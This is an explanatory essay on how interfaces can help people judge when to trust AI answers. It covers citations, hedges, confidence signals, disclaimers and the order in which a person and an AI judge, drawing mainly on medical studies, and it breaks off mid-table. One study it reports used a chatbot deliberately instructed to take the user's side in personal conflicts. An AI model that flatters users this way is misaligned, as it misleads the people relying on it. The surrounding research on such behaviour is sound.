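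What a user can conclude from an explanation matters more than its form. Highlighted text fails for the film review but works for a factual question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. The explanation doesn't have to reflect how the AI reached its answer, as long as it contains what the user needs to check that answer.

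For some questions, an explanation needs to compare the chosen answer with the alternatives. Fok and Weld give the example of a user who must find the nearest of three exits from a maze. Showing a route to the exit the AI chose proves that it can be reached, but not that the others are further away. They predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would. Diagnosis usually requires a similar comparison. A headache and sensitivity to light are good reasons to suspect a migraine, but they don't rule out bleeding in the brain, which can cause both. A more useful explanation would compare the two conditions and name what distinguishes them, such as whether the headache came on suddenly, which the patient can check from memory. This explanation would still fail if the AI left out the dangerous alternative.

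A check can also expose faulty reasoning without showing that the answer is wrong. If the AI's route passes through a wall, its reasoning was wrong, but the exit it chose may still be right. Similarly, if software diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to disregard the software, but the patient may still have cancer. The radiologist still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation prevents blind acceptance but saves no time.

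The rule applies to single decisions. Fok and Weld accept that explanations that faithfully reflect an AI's reasoning may help people learn over time where it fails, or help developers find its faults. This would fit the previous section, where explanations seemed to help mainly in experiments where participants learned which answers were right. A hospital might therefore reasonably show radiologists what influenced its software's output if they will later see the biopsy results, but a patient with one question gets little from the same display.

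### What sources add

A source lets users compare an answer with something the AI did not write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. When participants repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, they asked for sources more often. Over both rounds, there were 11 cases in which participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked sources. One participant, asked about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, believed ChatGPT's answer until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

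The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a prepared AI reply to every question. Half the replies were wrong. A reply could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages across the right and wrong replies.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
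|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The effect was modest, and people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had kept only hard questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which probably made the wrong answers easy to believe.

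Whether designers should show sources without an explanation depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment. They would judge about 74% of answers correctly with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. In 1,000 answers, leaving out the explanation would prevent about 9 accepted errors but cause people to reject about 59 more right answers. It would be worthwhile only if accepting an error did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which could be true of advice about an emergency but is unlikely to be true of trivia. The calculation is rough, since people would probably trust a more accurate AI more.

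Much of the benefit probably went to the minority who opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but left them closed. Those who opened a source also spent twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so careful people may have been more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly. Even after opening a source, people gave the wrong answer in most cases where the AI was wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

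When the AI was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although more than two thirds of those answers were still wrong. Overreliance fell, but the users who remained mistaken may have become harder to correct.

Some errors were visible in the explanations themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes just under half. Participants accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Because most participants accepted the contradictory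 answers, Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies. In the Brazil example, software could divide the two population figures and point out the conflict.

### How an unopened citation misleads

Outside the laboratory, people open sources even less often. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

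The 1% may be slightly too low, since the researchers matched clicks only to the first three sources. It also doesn't show that people were careless, because many searches are about things that hardly need checking. But even people who should be checking seem to do so rarely. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

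A citation is only a sign that a source exists unless the user opens it. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, describe earlier research in which even irrelevant citations raised trust in an answer, though trust fell sharply among people who looked at them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about the news, found that how often a system cited sources did not correspond to how accurate it was.

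A missing citation can be more informative, if users notice it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when it came without sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". Answers may lack sources when the stakes are highest. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. Most cited sources, 8.5 on average, but 327 cited none. The questions whose overviews had no citations were nearly twice as long on average, and overviews were less likely to cite anything as questions became more complex and riskier. When an answer to a risky question has no sources, a designer could withhold it or label it clearly instead of relying on users to notice.

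Sohn and colleagues tried to get people to open citations by adding "I'm not sure" to some answers. Some citations supported the answer, and others led to a real but unrelated page. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer included the phrase and 30% when it didn't. Those who opened the source used what they found, accepting 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with a mismatched one.

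The experiment had only six participants, however, and Sohn and colleagues report how often people accepted answers but not how often they were right to, which matters more. Half of the answers were right, whether or not the citation matched, so a participant who rejected an answer because of a bad citation may have rejected a right answer. Oddly, the figures taken at face value also imply that people accepted nearly every answer with an unopened mismatched source but only about three fifths of those with an unopened matching source, although they had no way to tell the two apart. The experiment is a reason to run a larger one, and perhaps to try a brief expression of doubt, but it does not show that the combination improves decisions.

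### Making a citation cheap to check

To check a citation, users must work out which claim it is meant to support, open it, find the relevant passage, and decide whether the passage supports the claim and whether to trust the source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the three links came at the end of the reply, so participants had to do all of this themselves. Placing each citation beside its claim removes the first step. Linking to the exact passage removes the search, and showing the passage in a small preview lets users stay on the page.

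All nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 could place references in the text, and seven showed a preview when the user pointed at a reference. In every system, students pointed at references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that more users would read a passage in a preview than a page behind a link. The study was small and the students mostly did neither, so designers should measure whether previews lead to better decisions as well as whether people look at them. References in the text also add clutter, so it may be better to reserve them for claims that would change what the user does.

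A short quotation in a preview can be accurate and still mislead. ChatGPT's reply to the man with double vision was that visual disturbance after his procedure was possible and usually temporary. A hospital leaflet might well contain that sentence, followed by a warning to seek help at once if vision doubles. A preview of only the first sentence would have supported the claim and left out the warning. Showing the surrounding sentences helps, and so does choosing passages that support the advice to wait or to act, not just the background facts.

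Even a perfect citation helps users catch only some errors. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an answer can be wrong when an AI looks up facts before replying: the AI may misstate the evidence it found, the search may have returned the wrong evidence, or the search and answer may be faithful to a database that contains an error. A citation beside the claim helps users catch misstated evidence, but to catch a bad search they need to see what the AI searched for.

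Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a question about why spinach is good for gout. An early version of their system recognised gout as something to look up, but not spinach. The only sign of this was that a table of search terms had no row for spinach. Their finished tool, made for food scientists, shows the evidence before the answer and lets users correct the search and run it again. In a trial, six researchers inspected the evidence before revealing the answer and traced some discrepancies to their causes. But when a fact was missing from both the search results and the user's own knowledge, the user could not notice the omission. Patients usually have much less expertise than food scientists, so showing them the evidence will protect them less from omissions.

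Designers can have software do some of this checking before it shows an answer. The software can confirm that each link works and that each quoted sentence appears on the linked page. It can do this for every user, including the great majority who will never open the link. Deciding whether the sentence supports the claim is harder, since it requires understanding both. A second language model can attempt it, but may make the same mistake as the first.

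### When a computer can check the whole answer

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an entire proof. If an AI wrote a proof ten million lines long, a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to read it, even without checking whether it was correct.

If an AI writes a proof in the language Lean, a computer checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Users then don't have to read the proof, understand its argument or trust the AI.

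People still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known series at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of exactly one half. Stating this in Lean takes a few lines, plus the definitions they depend on. A mathematician has to read these and make sure that they describe the usual zeta function, leave out no zeros that should count, and assume nothing that still needs proof. Mistakes are easy to make. Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formal statement that involves division may mean something slightly different from what its author intended, and the computer would then correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement.

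With a proof of this kind, users have much less to check, and they judge whether the AI was asked the right question instead of whether its answer is correct. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to colour a large network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, may take an enormous search, but a finished colouring can be checked by looking at each connection once. When a task is like this, designers should ask the AI for an output that software can check, and tell the user plainly what the software checked. If an agent reorganises a company's accounts, software might confirm that the totals still match, while the user confirms that matching totals are what the company needs.

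Most medical advice has no such checker. Nobody can prove from fixed rules and the facts in a conversation that a headache is safe to leave until tomorrow. The decisive fact may be missing, as when a patient does not mention that the pain came on suddenly. The facts may also be insufficient to settle the matter. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications identical in every detail, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Two patients can likewise describe the same symptoms and have different illnesses. Medical advice also depends on how much risk a person will accept to avoid a wasted trip to hospital, which no proof can determine.

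Software can still check parts of the advice. The examples in the table show how the check and the remaining human work fit together.

| Part of the output | What software can check | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A child's dose, calculated from body weight | The arithmetic, and whether the dose is within the permitted range | Whether the recorded weight is right and the child needs the medicine |
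| A new prescription | Conflicts with the allergies and medicines on record | Whether the record is complete and what the patient really takes |
| A quotation from a guideline | Whether those words appear in the current version | Whether the guideline applies to this patient |
| Advice to wait at home | Whether the patient has reported any symptom on a fixed list of danger signs | Whether waiting is safe |

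The last row needs the most care. Checking advice against a list of danger signs can catch an error, but finding no match doesn't show that the advice is right. If the interface then marks the advice with a green tick and the word "checked", users may reasonably think the software has confirmed that it is safe to wait. The tick would reassure them without helping them check the advice, like a citation they never open. A label such as "no conflict with the medicines on your record" is less reassuring, but it shows patients what the software compared and lets them notice if a medicine they bought last week is missing from the record.

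## Showing how unsure the system is

When neither the user nor software can check an answer, an interface can still show how likely that answer is to be wrong. It can print a standing disclaimer, word doubtful answers less firmly, give a percentage, colour an answer red or green, highlight the doubtful words, or decline to answer. Any of these signals can improve decisions only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and users act on it.

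### Disclaimers that never change

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The company writes this notice without estimating whether a particular answer is correct, so it stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the notice may change how much advice people take without helping them decide which advice to refuse.

A disclaimer could prompt people to check the system's output, and in one experiment it seems to have done so. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars, perhaps because people can recheck an argument but can't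 see all the beans in a jar. This is modest evidence, since each person answered only two logic questions.

The disclaimer and the two other interventions that Bo and colleagues tested changed behaviour, but mostly by making people take less advice, good or bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) is therefore not quite accurate when it cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

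The result was more encouraging in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), where a warning helped people spot false AI content without making them significantly more doubtful of true content. But these participants were rating how truthful the content was, so they were already looking for mistakes. Someone who asks about a headache wants to know what to do and may never consider whether the reply is accurate.

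In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when the users were wrong reduced trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but did not clearly change how far people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to make amends.

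Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI without reducing its influence, but their results are less conclusive. The two explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 reduction in the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. A small benefit is still possible, though a large one is unlikely. Advice about a quarrel also differs from a factual answer because users cannot look up who was right.

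Models have largely stopped adding their own medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a statement that the model was not a medical professional, or could not give medical advice, fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a disclaimer. Over the whole period, disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety (2.5%) than in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%).

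Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the warnings seems more valuable than putting them everywhere, because users have little reason to keep reading a notice that is always there.

### Where an estimate of confidence comes from

To show more doubt about some answers than others, software needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. The simplest method is to prompt the model for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

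The error depended on the difficulty of the question, so designers cannot correct it by subtracting nine points. Most models were underconfident on science trivia and overconfident on logic puzzles. In another test, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. For guesses that had to be right to within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true chance was about 10%, according to US life tables. A model's stated confidence therefore tends to be most misleading on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

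When asked to guess lifespans, models that reason at length before answering were about as accurate as the other models, but their stated confidence was much closer to their accuracy. Across all versions of the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 53% and its accuracy 54%, while the older Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 53%. Today's models may be better still, but designers should test the model they plan to use on the kinds of questions their users ask.

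Software can also use *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For a multiple-choice question, software can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a short free answer, it can ask the model whether the answer is true and read the probability of the token "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which token probabilities were more accurate than asking models to state their confidence. The method is harder to apply to a long reply, which may contain a dozen claims of varying quality.

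A third method is to ask several models the same question and treat disagreement as a warning, though this misses mistakes they all share.

Whichever method designers choose, good calibration is not enough. A system that is right 79% of the time could attach "79%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, yet the number would tell users no more than a disclaimer does. The estimate also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

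$$\text{AUC}=P(C_{\text{right}}>C_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

### What readers infer from a fluent answer

Steyvers and colleagues used this measure to compare models' token probabilities with the confidence of people who read the models' answers. Across their two main experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. They saw the model's explanation with each answer, but not the model's confidence.

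The three models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The software thus held useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers. Readers also greatly overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the exam questions. They may overestimate accuracy less in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

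In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, typically about 65 to 115 words, than in answers with short ones of about 25 to 35 words. They were least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (0.54) than with the phrase alone (0.57). Adding a paragraph of reasoning to a doubtful answer may undo some of the effect of admitting the doubt.

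Readers were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure", and most confident with "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matched its wording to its token probabilities by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In those ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

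Participants could tell when an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one, so their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across all the exam experiments, people who gave a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. When users lack expertise, a warning should therefore come with something they can do about it, such as a source to read, a missing fact to supply or a person to call.

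### Numbers, hedges and the word "I"

Designers can show a system's estimate of its uncertainty as a number or in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that numbers are more precise but that even experts often misinterpret them, while people tend to find words more intuitive. It might help to explain what the number means, for instance that about 80 of the last 100 answers with this rating were right. This requires a record of past answers, and the user must still decide whether 80% is good enough.

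Kim and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the experiment on sources, tested ways of wording uncertainty with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Copilot replies. Half the replies were wrong. In one group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but".

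| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |

The researchers estimated each column separately, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two. Only the first-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly above the level without hedges, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant. A hedge on a particular answer reduced agreement more in the impersonal group (from 85% to 71%) than in the first-person group (from 80% to 73%). The experiment is therefore good evidence that hedging can help, but weak evidence that it matters whether the hedge is in the first person.

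The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so they gave no clue to whether an answer was right. They probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. In a small experiment by Sohn and colleagues, "I'm not sure" similarly led people to open more citations. The hedges may also have made the first-person group warier of the AI in general. Even when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, that group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge.

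People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw none), so a company may hesitate to use them. Hedges could also become less effective once people have seen the same phrase a hundred times, and an experiment with eight questions cannot test this. If hedges appear only on doubtful answers, users at least have a reason to keep noticing them.

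Wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. Participants in the first-person group more often attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations (21% compared with 7%), while those in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting evidence. Designers could choose wording that identifies what the software is unsure about. Unlike "It's unclear", the sentence "I can't tell without knowing whether the pain came on suddenly" shows a patient what information to give.

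### Highlighting the doubtful words

A hedge applies to a whole answer, but usually only part of it is doubtful. Designers can instead highlight the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance when people searched for information. In their own experiment, however, highlighting affected reliance less than the other two interventions did, and people's impressions of the advice got worse.

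A token's probability reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. A model may give "begins" and "starts" similar probabilities in a sentence that is true either way, and the software would then highlight a harmless word. The model may also give a high probability to the wrong dose, which would stay unmarked. Bo and colleagues point out that users need to know this to interpret the colours correctly, and few patients will know it.

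Highlighting also cannot show what an answer leaves out. In the reply to the man with double vision, every word about temporary visual disturbance may have been likely and accurate, but highlighting would not have shown that the advice to seek care at once was missing.

### Two trials with physicians in Lahore

Two trials from Lahore, Pakistan, suggest that colour signals may help doctors, who often have enough knowledge to act on a warning. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), measured how much harm wrong advice does. In it, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

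Half the physicians received recommendations without errors and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The others received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The group that saw errors also made less accurate first-choice diagnoses (76.1% compared with 90.5%). Since only half their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large as the average. All the physicians had both the AI and the training, so the trial measured the effect of the errors but not whether the AI or the training helped overall.

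In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers report that the group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

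Under the registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, the light's color depended on the average of confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between. Averaging can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it does not remove overconfidence that all three share.

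The planted errors probably made the light look better than it would in a hospital, because the three models were judging mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use, ChatGPT would be rating advice that contained its own mistakes, and the other two models might make the same ones.

The trial also cannot show which signal worked, because the same physicians saw both. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was the same for every case, so it acted as a general disclaimer. If it produced most of the gain, a hospital could get most of the benefit without paying for three more models. Testing each signal separately would settle this. The interval is also wide, and its lower end would be a very small improvement.

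The two trials do not establish that the signals repair about half the damage, even though scores rose 7.6 points in the second and fell 14 in the first. The second trial had no group with error-free advice, and it used a newer model. Its headline score also combines all six cases, so readers cannot tell from it whether physicians with the signals rejected more good advice as well as more bad. Both trials used written cases, small samples and a far higher error rate than a working product should have.

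### What a green light lets through

The rate of errors has a large effect on what a coloured light means. Suppose a system's answers are wrong 15% of the time, and a light turns red for 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. All other answers get a green light. In 1,000 answers, 150 are wrong, and 105 of those get a red light. So do 85 of the 850 right answers. Answers with a red light are therefore wrong about 55% of the time (105 out of 190), and those with a green light about 6% of the time (45 out of 810).

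That difference is useful, but 45 of the 150 errors (30%) still appear under a green light. The table shows what the same light would mean in systems with other error rates.

| Advice wrong overall | Red lights in 1,000 answers | Red advice that is wrong | Green advice that is wrong | Errors under green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130 | 27% | 2% | 15 |
| 15% | 190 | 55% | 6% | 45 |
| 50%, as in the second trial | 400 | 88% | 25% | 150 |

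In a trial where half the advice given to physicians is wrong, this red light is nearly always justified. In a product that is wrong only 5% of the time, nearly three in four red lights would be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them. The table also applies to easy and hard questions within one product. If the system is usually right but wrong on half of the rare, complicated cases, a green light is much less reliable on those cases than its overall record suggests.

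Whether the light helps also depends on how people treat green answers. Suppose that, without a light, users catch 40% of errors, or 60 of the 150. With the light, let $r$ be the share of errors they catch under red and $g$ the share they catch under green. They catch more errors than before only if

$$105r+45g>60.$$

If users stop checking green answers altogether, they have to catch more than 57% of the errors in red answers to let through fewer errors than before. At exactly 57%, they let through as many errors as before but check only 190 answers instead of 1,000, which a busy clinic may consider worthwhile.

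There is some evidence that people don't relax so completely. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some people saw impersonal hedges on some answers and others saw no hedges. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, both groups did equally well, getting about 33% of these questions right. But the hedges were random, so participants had no good reason to trust an answer more when it lacked one. Users who find over several months that a light is usually right may well become less careful. Designers can reduce this risk by marking only doubtful answers, since a green light can look like approval. They can also make a red light do more than change colour, such as making the user pause before accepting the answer.

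### When to withhold the answer

If an answer is likely enough to be wrong, the user may be better off without it. The results of Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of where that point lies. People who saw the AI's answer without hedges were right 88.5% of the time when the AI was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. People without the AI were right on 77.9% and 64.7% of the same questions. If $p$ is the chance that the AI's answer is right, showing it helps when

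$$0.885p+0.330(1-p)>0.779p+0.647(1-p),$$

which is when $p$ is above about 75%. With the accuracy of the first-person group, the answer is worth showing once $p$ is above about 58%. Hedging thus makes it reasonable to show answers that would otherwise do more harm than good.

Red advice in the example is right only 45% of the time, which is below both thresholds. Users like those in the experiment would probably do better if the system withheld it. The system would then decline 190 questions in 1,000, withholding 105 wrong answers and 85 right ones. It would still give the 45 wrong answers marked green, because a system that uses an estimate to decide when to decline misses the same errors as the estimate.

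The thresholds suit only people who can look up the answer themselves. Participants in the experiment had a search engine and questions with known answers. A patient at home may turn to another chatbot, or take the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. The harm a mistake would do also matters, but the calculation gives a missed emergency and a needless trip to hospital the same weight.

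A system can still help a patient when it can't name the cause of a symptom. If it cannot tell a migraine from a brain bleed, it can say so, ask whether the headache came on suddenly, and tell the patient to seek emergency care if it did. If the patient can't say and the other symptoms fit a bleed, the system can still recommend urgent care, because that advice doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

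## Deciding who judges first and when to slow the user down

Designers who show a system's answer must also decide when to show it. Timing matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgments towards it. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis of migraine before the case notes starts from migraine and needs a reason to abandon it, whereas one who has already written down "brain bleed" will notice that the AI's answer is different.

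### Four sequences

The person and the AI can work in four main sequences, which differ in who can influence whom and in how much human time they take.

| Sequence | Main danger | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: the person sees the AI's answer, then decides | The person anchors on the AI | Often the least, if a person handles every case |
| Human first: the person records an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise | The person clings to the first answer | A full judgment and a second look at every case |
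| Independent: both record an answer, and software shows where they differ | Both make the same mistake, and nobody looks again | A full judgment, and a second look only at disagreements |
| Sorting: the AI decides which cases get more human attention | A serious case gets too little | The least overall, since people skip whole readings |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. But people who commit to an answer may then judge the AI by whether it agrees with them. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. Some of this is reasonable, because agreement between two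 competent judges is evidence that both are right. It becomes a problem when users dismiss recommendations they disagree with, because only those can change the decision.

### AI as first or second opinion in diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two sequences with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

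In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers after reading its analysis. The system could also produce a table that compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Graders scored the answers without knowing where they came from.

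| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% | Not reported separately |
| Physicians, then AI | 82% | 11 min 28 s |
| AI, then physicians | 85% | 10 min 31 s |
| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

Both sequences did better than ordinary resources, but the three-point difference between them could easily be chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary results in a trial the researchers call exploratory, so it is only weak support for always putting the AI first, though it does justify a larger trial.

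The time difference of 57 seconds could also be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. At 92 seconds per case, asking for an answer first would add about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases.

*The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an unnamed study in which doctors working with ChatGPT beat both doctors alone and ChatGPT alone, but only when ChatGPT went first. If this was the same trial, the published results don't support the claim, because the AI-first group scored slightly below the AI alone and who went first made no clear difference to the total score.

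The AI also seemed to anchor on the physicians' answers. Its instructions told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but both arrived in the same message. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's lists with physicians' original diagnoses in 58 encounters from two of the cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't. The researchers decided on this comparison after reading the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the gap is very large.

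A physician in the second-opinion group could therefore mistake the AI's repetition of their own view for independent agreement. Designers can prevent this by sending the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the physician has committed to their own. Neither group in the trial worked this way, so the trial did not test fully independent judgments.

The second opinion helped more often than it hurt. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). Some of the rise may have come from looking at the case twice, since the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues credit their custom design for the improvement. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in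 the earlier trial, so experience may also explain part of the improvement.

### Letting AI decide how many people look

In traditional breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select the scans that needed two readers. The AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans.

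*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

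| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
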